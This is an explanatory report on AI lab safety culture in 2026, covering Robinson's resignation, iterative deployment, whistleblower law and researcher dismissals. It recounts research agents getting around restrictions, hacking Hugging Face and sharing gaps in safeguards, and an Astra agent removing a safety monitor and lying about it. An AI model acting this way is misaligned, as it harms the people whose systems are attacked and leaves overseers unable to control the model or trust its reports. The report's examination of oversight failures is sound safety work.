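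Speed is the hardest explanation to assess. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering a serious compromise, which suggests that it was in a hurry. But the model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and neither document mentions a deadline. Production pressure can exist without a deadline, because an on-call employee has to justify stopping a colleague's experiment but usually doesn't have to justify letting it run.

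Divided responsibility is the best supported of these explanations, but habit probably best explains the June decision. Speed may be a cause of both, because people in a hurry tend to fix what is broken and move on. One safety leader who had just left OpenAI considered speed central.

### David Robinson's argument

David Robinson published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express. He left after the company's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, departed and around the time OpenAI dismissed three researchers over their handling of sensitive information.

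Robinson thinks the trouble begins with the confidence of very successful people. It produces "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", which leads OpenAI to rely on iterative deployment. Mint describes this as a culture of "move fast and fix things". But a company that discovers problems when they occur will certainly have occasional failures, and these get bigger as the models become more capable. Robinson asks readers to imagine agents that work like teams of hackers, never sleep, and hold a hospital's computers for ransom.

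He therefore wants AI companies to run "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken*. Such places use several layers of protection and slow, careful planning to keep one person's inevitable mistake from leading to disaster. He wants AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also says that before anyone builds much more capable systems, researchers need new science to ensure that these systems behave well when nobody is watching. He does not think specific rules or new laws would be enough without a change in culture.

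Robinson called the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate", as quoted in Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. He has a point about the industry, since Anthropic and Meta both disclosed after the attack that their own models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's reporting lines are therefore unlikely to be the only cause. But these companies also run similar tests on similar technology, so the shared pattern does not show that speed is the cause.

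He is a stronger witness than Jacob Coxon, who had spent four months at Anthropic. He oversaw 12 safety reports, so he has seen how much time OpenAI allows for them and what happens when a result arrives late. But the Hugging Face failure happened earlier in the process, during research, and press accounts of the essay do not suggest that he handled the warnings in May or June. His explanation of the incident is an informed judgement about OpenAI's habits and adds no new facts about who told whom.

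Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson also wrote in his essay that he thought he should have stayed and fought for a different approach, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible. Staff at OpenAI can evidently argue about a particular launch, but on this account even a senior employee could not find an opportunity to question whether the whole approach was wrong.

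### The case for iterative deployment

Defenders of iterative deployment point out that nobody can foresee everything a new model will do. Tests miss faults that users soon expose, such as GPT-4o's flattery. If a company releases its models in small steps, the first failures happen while the models are still fairly weak, and customers, regulators and competitors get time to adapt. A company that kept its models to itself for years would avoid these failures but might then release something far more capable to people with no experience of it.

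The Hugging Face incident gives this view some unexpected support. OpenAI had tested the models without the instructions and monitoring it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. When it later added ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. The company's review system for coding agents would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These are OpenAI's own results, some preliminary, but they suggest that its products were much safer than its test setup. If OpenAI developed those protections partly through experience with customers, iterative deployment deserves some of the credit.

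Releasing models gradually did not protect Hugging Face, because it limits the harm a model can do to the public after release, and these agents did their damage before release. Hugging Face was not a customer that had agreed to try a new product and report its faults.

Robinson's claim that failures will grow depends partly on how quickly accidents become rarer and how quickly they become more harmful. If *p* is the chance that a generation of models causes a serious accident and *s* is the size of the harm if it does, the expected harm is *p* × *s*. If the company learns enough from each generation to halve *p*, but greater capability triples *s*, the expected harm rises by half with every generation. After four generations it is about five times as large, even though accidents have become much rarer. If the company learns faster and cuts *p* to a quarter each time while *s* still triples,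 the expected harm falls. Nobody has measured either rate for AI, so people who agree about the logic can still disagree about the policy.

The calculation also leaves out accidents that a company cannot learn from because they cannot be undone. Altman and Pachocki's comparison with cars works because even a terrible crash harms relatively few people, and everyone else can still improve the roads. Robinson is concerned about a permanent loss of control over AI, after which there might be no next version to improve.

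Trial and error also works only if someone notices the errors. In May and June, before the July breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI employees saw that agents had got around their restrictions. Iterative deployment is meant to make use of small, early failures like this one, but the company did not learn from it in time. This counts more against OpenAI's ability to carry out its policy than against the policy itself. Robinson could reply that a company rushing from launch to launch will always miss some small failures, in which case the policy and the pace are hard to separate.

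The scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus made a similar complaint in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, writing that the industry addresses problems "with afterthought, rather than forethought". OpenAI told Robinson that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. By then it had done both. The pause in training came only after the attack, so it does not refute the complaint. OpenAI's decision that same week to scrap a planned release is a better answer, because the company acted on concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing, before the model was released.

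### Would nuclear safety methods have helped?

Nuclear operators generally have to establish why a reactor shut down unexpectedly before they restart it. Of the nuclear industry's habits, this one would have mattered most in July. OpenAI knew the immediate cause of the outage, but it restarted the tests without finding out why so many agents had been using the server or what its own on-call staff had learned ten days earlier. A rule requiring someone to collect all earlier reports about a system before approving a restart would have delayed the tests by perhaps a few days, and following it requires no theory of how AI models think.

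Aviation's practice of independent accident investigation would also work well for AI. People who do not work for the airline examine the crash and the decisions that led to it. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of misbehaviour by AI agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The Hugging Face case shows why these investigators need to choose the period they study. If the company chooses it, they may explain the incident well but never examine the warnings missed before it.

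Layers of protection are harder to copy. Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if an agent finds a weakness that they all share once in every 1,000 attempts, they fail together about a thousand times as often. Nuclear engineers also worry about shared weaknesses, such as a flood that disables both the main pumps and the spare ones. Unlike a flood, OpenAI's agents searched for gaps and told one another what they had found. The company now says that its safeguards must be independent and that it should never assume any one of them is fully robust. This is sound advice, but the company has no good way to calculate how much protection the safeguards give.

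Reactor operators also have well-understood physics and designs that change little for decades, so they know which readings are dangerous and can write procedures in advance. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had a roughly correct description of what the agents were doing but, as far as anyone has disclosed, no agreed standard for whether it was dangerous. OpenAI's new list of behaviours that staff must escalate includes attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents. The list would have covered this incident, but OpenAI acknowledges that the next one may look different.

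A company could require a pause and a report to someone outside the team whenever an agent crosses a boundary the company has set, even if the crossing looks harmless. Both the May sighting and the June alert would have met this test. Such a rule seems more workable than treating anything unexplained as dangerous until somebody explains it. That broader rule is right for a reactor, which should behave the same way every day, but AI researchers see unexplained behaviour all the time, and applying it strictly would constantly stop their work. Staff would then have a reason to rate alerts as less serious than they were, the same kind of distortion that Karnofsky saw in Anthropic's old policy.

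The older industries became careful partly through trial and error, and Tom's Hardware notes that they learned from disasters that killed thousands of people. Working with reactors does not guarantee caution, since the operators at Chernobyl ran a delayed test under production pressure. Robinson proposes that AI companies borrow what these industries learned without repeating the accidents. The companies could do much of that now for reporting, restarting and investigating, but there is little to borrow for predicting what a more capable model will do, which is presumably why he also asks for new science.

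Of his two examples, a nuclear plant changes slowly, but a busy airport handles hundreds of flights a day. Its controllers still keep aircraft apart, and they can order a pilot to abandon a landing seconds before touchdown because everyone has agreed beforehand who gives the order and that the pilot will obey without arguing. OpenAI's on-call staff could apparently recommend stopping a test, but the company has only since begun to specify who makes that decision.

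## Speaking up at OpenAI, from the 2024 exit agreements to the dismissals of October 2026

An employee who recommends stopping a test at OpenAI may risk only an awkward conversation, but some people who objected to the company's decisions have risked their jobs and, until 2024, shares they had already earned. Fear of such losses may lead staff to keep a warning to themselves even if they know who should hear it.

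### The exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in company equity that vests, or becomes theirs, in stages. People who leave a technology company normally keep their vested equity, but those leaving OpenAI had to sign an exit agreement or risk losing it. The agreement barred them for life from criticising the company, and also barred them from revealing that the agreement existed.

Vox published these terms in May 2024, the week Jan Leike resigned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused to sign them when he left that spring. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as AI approached human-level ability, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

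Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But a threat like this can work even if nobody carries it out, because departing employees have to decide based on the papers in front of them. Altman also said he had not known about the provision. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity.

Former employees who signed the agreement could not mention it, even to explain why they stayed silent. Outsiders could easily mistake their silence for satisfaction with the company.

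OpenAI backed down quickly. It removed the non-disparagement clauses from future contracts and released former employees from theirs, except where the promise was mutual, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. Anthropic also dropped such terms from its standard agreements. But OpenAI kept its confidentiality agreements. It states on its website that people may raise concerns but may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

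Most companies make this distinction, and OpenAI has good reasons to. But it is hard for a safety researcher to apply, because the evidence that a model is dangerous is often secret too. Mrinank Sharma had the same difficulty at Anthropic.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements were illegally restrictive. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, one of them told the *Washington Post* that the contracts signaled that the company did not want employees talking to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected such disclosures. Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint the next month in a letter to Altman (Grassley, 2024) and later sponsored the main federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

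### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity;
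- to create an anonymous way to raise risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because these laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were legal.

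Their last request, the most controversial, would let an employee decide when a company's secrets should become public. An employee who judged wrongly could give valuable information to a competitor or an attacker. The signatories tried to limit this danger by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) criticized the signatories for giving few details of what the companies had done wrong, but noted that their confidentiality agreements might be the reason. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell from such a letter whether its signatories have nothing to reveal or are forbidden to reveal it. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial. It had also introduced an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, that April.

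OpenAI has since met most of the first request and part of the second, but it has never accepted the last. Signing did not obviously ruin anyone's career. AIWI notes that Neel Nanda still works at Google DeepMind and that two former OpenAI signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. But every named signatory from OpenAI had already left the company.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

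OpenAI had fired two researchers that April, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Information first reported the firings, and The Decoder relayed its report in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Silicon UK reported that it was unclear at the time what the two had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, described his dismissal in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said he had written a memo about OpenAI's weak protection against theft by foreign governments and, after a serious security incident, shared it with some board members. The company gave him a formal warning. When it later fired him, it cited a document about preparing for advanced AI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed anything sensitive first and that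 sharing such drafts was normal at the time. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he considered public knowledge. He also said the company had told him that the security memo was a major reason he was fired rather than warned.

OpenAI said that the concerns he raised, including to the board, did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

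Others at OpenAI shared Aschenbrenner's worry about security. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, published by The Indian Express, cites five people who said that employees told the company's leaders and board, both before and after 2022, that outsiders could obtain its technology fairly easily. Some employees came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. These accounts make Aschenbrenner's memo look reasonable, but they do not establish why OpenAI fired him. Someone who wants a company to guard its secrets better should also expect it to object when its documents are shared with outsiders. Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagreed about whether the document he shared contained a secret and who was entitled to decide.

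### How OpenAI came to dismiss three researchers

OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026 over a similar disagreement. The *Wall Street Journal* interviewed the researchers and the company for the most detailed account, which is available from Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Wang, on monitoring the "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes down while it works on a problem. Investigators had relied on this written reasoning to understand why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal asking companies not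 to adopt them.

Balesni posted a link to the draft in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

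Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help examine the agents' logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to protect the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little.

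On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its reasoning visible. Pachocki called the article "confused". OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, the company called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

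### What the two sides say

OpenAI said it found that the researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a 9 October statement that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces, OpenAI's research leaders referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns.

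The three had published the letter the day before, addressing it to OpenAI's board and several of its safety bodies. In it, they said they had acted "within the working norms of the time" (quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). They denied being The Information's source and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to the Associated Press (2026).

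Both sides accept that the researchers had raised safety concerns and had dealings with outside experts, and that some of them used Signal. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security precaution throughout Silicon Valley. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters.

The three say they were given different explanations. Korbak was told that he had communicated with a third party through unsanctioned channels, but he wrote that "talking to METR was my job." Balesni was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. A spokeswoman told the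 *Journal* that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its reason for firing Wang particularly unclear. All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, lists using unapproved communication channels and unauthorised disclosure to third parties as examples of misconduct. The company also had reason to worry about spies. Less than two weeks after the dismissals, federal agents arrested one of its engineers and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI had tolerated strong criticism from Korbak, who had written publicly, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does." This counts against the simplest retaliation theory, that OpenAI fires anyone who complains.

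The researchers' claim about working norms could still be true. Employees often ignore a written rule for months with their managers' knowledge, and the company can then enforce it against people it finds troublesome. To judge whether that happened here, outsiders would need to know how many other employees used Signal for work and what happened to them. Outsiders also don't know what the "significant breach" was or what the deleted messages said. Because the messages are gone, the researchers cannot use them to clear themselves and OpenAI cannot use them to prove a leak.

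Motives can also be mixed. Managers who are tired of arguing with someone may sincerely believe that this person has broken their trust, on evidence they would have overlooked for a colleague they liked. OpenAI's leaders could then honestly deny firing anyone for speaking out, even if the arguments had affected their judgement.

In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz notes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, given OpenAI's history. He also suggests that Aschenbrenner's case may explain why OpenAI disclosed so little this time. OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner exactly why it fired him, and the company looked worse once he repeated the explanation in public. OpenAI says it keeps employment matters private, which is common and often fair to the people involved.

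### Why staff may keep quiet even if OpenAI was right

Colleagues who have not seen the evidence have to guess what the dismissals mean for them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee thinks there is a 75% chance that the three did something seriously wrong and a 25% chance that OpenAI was punishing their safety work. She estimates that speaking frankly to an outside evaluator carries a 20% chance of losing her job if OpenAI punishes such work, and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 20%, or 5.75%. A year earlier, when she thought retaliation was out of the question, it was 1%. So an employee who mostly believes the company can still see almost six times as much risk in speaking up than she did a year earlier.

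Even an employee who fully believes OpenAI knows only that three respected colleagues went too far in their dealings with outsiders, not which dealings are allowed. Her safest course is to avoid outsiders altogether, including those the company has asked her to help.

Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is weak evidence because he is a party to the dispute, but the fear he describes is what one would expect. Mowshowitz observed that people still at OpenAI had not commented on the case. They may have been afraid or may have thought it improper to discuss colleagues in public.

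OpenAI could reduce the second kind of fear without revealing anything about the three. In their letter, the researchers asked it to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Anthropic had recently done something similar when it gave METR access to its systems, telling employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. Such a rule would have restricted Balesni's work, but he would have known the limits beforehand.

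The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to stop working with outside evaluators. OpenAI instead signed agreements with Apollo Research and three others in November. But Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees, and there must be a record of formal conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). A record protects both sides if they later disagree about what someone said, but it may also make nervous employees say less.

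By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had not given evaluators the access it promised. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the arrangement and that Apollo could ask for more access. Neither identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

### Where an employee could take a warning

Suppose a tester at OpenAI plans three weeks of tests on whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and her managers end the tests after one week. She thinks stopping early is dangerous. OpenAI's policy clearly covers her complaint, because its examples of AI safety concerns include breaches of the Preparedness Framework and gaps in launch processes. The policy prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, meaning that they reasonably believe the concern needs attention.

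California law gives her narrower protection. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and has stricter rules for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. She tests for dangerous capabilities, so she is probably a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe one of two things.

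One thing she may report is that OpenAI has broken the law's transparency rules, which require a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. If OpenAI's framework promised three weeks of tests, the shortened test could be a violation that she may report without proving that anyone is in danger. If the framework promised only appropriate testing, she would have little evidence of a violation, so vague promises leave a company's staff with less to report.

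Otherwise, she needs reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A shortened test for weapons risks could qualify, but a shortened test for flattery of the kind GPT-4o showed probably would not, however many users the flattery harmed, because the harm would be spread over many separate conversations and is not of a listed kind.

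The table compares her options under the two texts.

| Whom she tells | OpenAI's policy | SB 53, if her concern qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected, and the manager must escalate promptly | Protected |
| Safety Advisory Group | Protected, but Compliance decides whether to escalate a formal report to the group | Protected if the member she tells is a covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
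| The board's Safety and Security Committee | Protected, but Compliance decides whether to escalate a formal report to the committee | Not named, but directors probably count as people with authority over her |
| A regulator | Protected, and she need not tell OpenAI first | Protected if she tells the state attorney general or a federal authority |
| An outside evaluator | Misconduct if she discloses confidential information without permission | No specific protection |
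| The press | Misconduct if she leaks confidential information | No specific protection |

Her manager is the quickest route, and OpenAI encourages staff to start with ordinary discussion, but in this case her managers made the decision she objects to. A letter that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives sent Altman on 29 October describes a similar situation. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) says the letter cites a *New York Times* report that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives allegedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. If this is accurate, the employees reached the right people, who put the schedule first. It would also be the most direct evidence yet that production pressure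 contributed to the attack.

If the tester is uncomfortable with the ordinary route, she can go to OpenAI's Compliance team, anonymously if she prefers. Compliance consults experts on whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, it may close the matter. If not, it can take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. This process makes sense for warnings that did not reach the right people, such as the sighting of OpenAI's agents on the internet in May 2026. It would help the tester less, because executives who knew that the test was short and went ahead anyway would pass the review.

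Internal reporting may also be too slow. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. SB 53 requires monthly updates to anyone who uses the anonymous channel that large developers must provide, and quarterly reports to officers and directors. The tests before GPT-4o's launch took a week. With monthly updates, the model could have been public for up to a month before a tester who raised a concern heard anything.

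Going to a regulator gives her the strongest protection, since both the company's policy and the law cover it. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI doubts that a report would lead to much action, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law, and no federal authority has clear jurisdiction over these risks. The institute also worries that staff will hesitate because they cannot tell whether a danger meets the threshold, which a risk of 49 deaths would not.

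An outside evaluator might understand her complaint best, but going to one would protect her less than any other option except the press. OpenAI's policy defines outside authorities as government bodies, so a nonprofit such as METR does not count. She could safely speak to an evaluator only as far as OpenAI has authorised it. The evaluators lack protection too, because SB 53 covers only employees.

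She may criticise OpenAI to a journalist as long as she reveals nothing confidential, but a vague complaint about rushed tests is easy to dismiss. She would have somewhat more freedom in the European Union. OpenAI's policy acknowledges that EU law may protect a public disclosure about a breach of EU law in limited circumstances, such as when she has already reported the problem and nobody acted in time, or when she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

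### What happens if the company fires her

SB 53 divides the burden of proof when a dismissal may have had mixed motives. The tester would first have to show that her protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. If it cited a rule she had broken, it would have to show that it would have fired her for breaking that rule even if she had never complained.

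She could also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continued, and the judge would have to consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. If she won, the court could make OpenAI pay her legal fees. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. That is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, so a lawsuit for damages would be a greater deterrent.

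This test might not help Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Balesni's conversations with an executive and a board member might count as protected reports, but only if he reasonably believed the new designs posed a specific and substantial danger or that OpenAI had broken the transparency rules. Messages to Greenblatt would probably not count, because Greenblatt was neither a government official nor an OpenAI employee. If a court accepted that protected reports had contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to produce the evidence it has so far kept private.

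### Federal bills

Congress had considered broader protection but not passed it by early November 2026. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill the strongest proposal and point out that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades. The bill would also stop companies from forcing whistleblowers' disputes into private arbitration.

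Supporters have tried several ways to pass these protections. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. That bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

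A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections, but it would override state regulation of AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Depending on the final wording, staff in California could gain federal protection but lose some of the state transparency rules whose violation they can now report.

These proposals mainly cover reports made to government or inside the company. None would clearly let a researcher send confidential material to a nonprofit evaluator, and OpenAI seems to have suspected something close to that in October.

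### Whether staff know and trust these routes

OpenAI's written policy on raising concerns compares well with those of its competitors. OpenAI published a version in October 2024, and the nonprofit AIWI and a group of experts then sent the company a detailed critique. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged the January 2026 revision the most comprehensive policy at any frontier AI company.

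There is much less evidence about what employees think. AIWI says it has evidence that many people at AI companies do not know, understand or trust their employers' whistleblowing policies. It campaigns for companies to publish these policies, so it has some interest in that finding. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), five developers, including OpenAI, answered detailed questions about their reporting systems. Because the companies answered rather than their staff, even an accurate description of an anonymous hotline would not show whether employees may be afraid to use it.

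A low number of hotline reports would also be ambiguous, because it could mean that staff have few worries or that they don't trust the hotline. OpenAI could learn more by asking employees anonymously whom they would tell about a shortened test and whether they would expect to suffer for speaking up.

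## The argument over slowing down at OpenAI and Anthropic, July to December 2026

The employees in the earlier cases mostly objected to a particular product, test or decision. In July 2026, more than a thousand people at competing AI companies, and some of their bosses, signed an open letter about a larger problem, the speed of the whole industry. They published the letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Over the next four months, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work. It is harder to establish how much their employees' arguments contributed to this, or how much time the slowdowns gained.

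### What the letter asked for

The signatories wanted the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. These would include technical tools and methods of governance. On the first day, 1,134 people signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the next day there were more than 1,200, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of the company's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026).

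Because such senior people had signed, an ordinary employee risked much less by signing than the OpenAI staff who had anonymously signed the "Right to Warn" letter two years earlier. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of dissent.

6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* reports that the signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They wanted society to have "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to pause. Someone could sign the letter while believing that nobody needed to slow down yet. OpenAI took roughly this position when it supported the letter, saying it believed the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

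Others wanted to slow down immediately. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), whose author had missed the letter while on vacation, blamed the speed on market competition and on the two leading companies' need to pay off debts and justify their valuations.

"Pacing" also has several meanings. *How to pace the US frontier*, a paper by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines it as controlling when AI above a certain level of capability is developed in a country or worldwide. By this definition, a company that stops training for two weeks has not paced AI development if a model above that level still arrives on the same date.

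### What the two companies slowed down

The table lists slowdowns that the two companies disclosed between August and November 2026.

| Company and work | Length | Reason | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, some training of its newest models | Two weeks, disclosed in August | The Hugging Face attack and the hacking ability of its next model, Astra | Later development and release of Astra |
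| OpenAI, its largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Stricter requirements for training environments | Delay to future versions of Astra |
| OpenAI, release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Halted on 28 September | Researchers' safety concerns | No new model on the eve of its developer conference |
| Anthropic, pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security and alignment, with no incident behind it | Part of a lead usually measured in months |
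| Anthropic, use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days after training | The risk of AI speeding up its own development | Two weeks of help from its best model |
| Anthropic, general release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Safeguards that lag behind the models | Delayed sales |

OpenAI paused first, for two weeks. During the pause it improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems and strengthened its alignment training, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and some small experimental runs were still on hold when the large run restarted. In August, a significant number of research workloads related to Astra and cybersecurity also had to wait until they met a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

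This pause is weak evidence that staff can slow a company by arguing, because it took a public accident to cause it. Sam Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees can also pressure a company by leaving. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff, including Johannes Heidecke, had already left.

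OpenAI published some results of its safety work on Astra. One test used the hardest tasks in ExploitGym to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests with its production safeguards switched off, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking work, compared with 59% for the older model. OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, so the pause can't explain all of this large improvement. Despite these results, Astra still behaved badly in use. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

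The halted release is better evidence that deliberation can work. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to its own researchers' concerns. The model had done worse in safety tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), and OpenAI gave up the launch even though its developer conference was about to begin. In April 2025 the company had released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. This time test results supported the doubts, and executives find those harder to dismiss than a feeling that a model is slightly off.

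In August, days before OpenAI announced a pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report and at first held that the safeguards described there made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* calls this a reversal of the two companies' usual roles. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing does not require a fixed delay, only "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety. By that standard, Anthropic could have been right to continue if its safeguards were good enough, but Anthropic itself was deciding whether they were.

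### How much time Anthropic's delay bought

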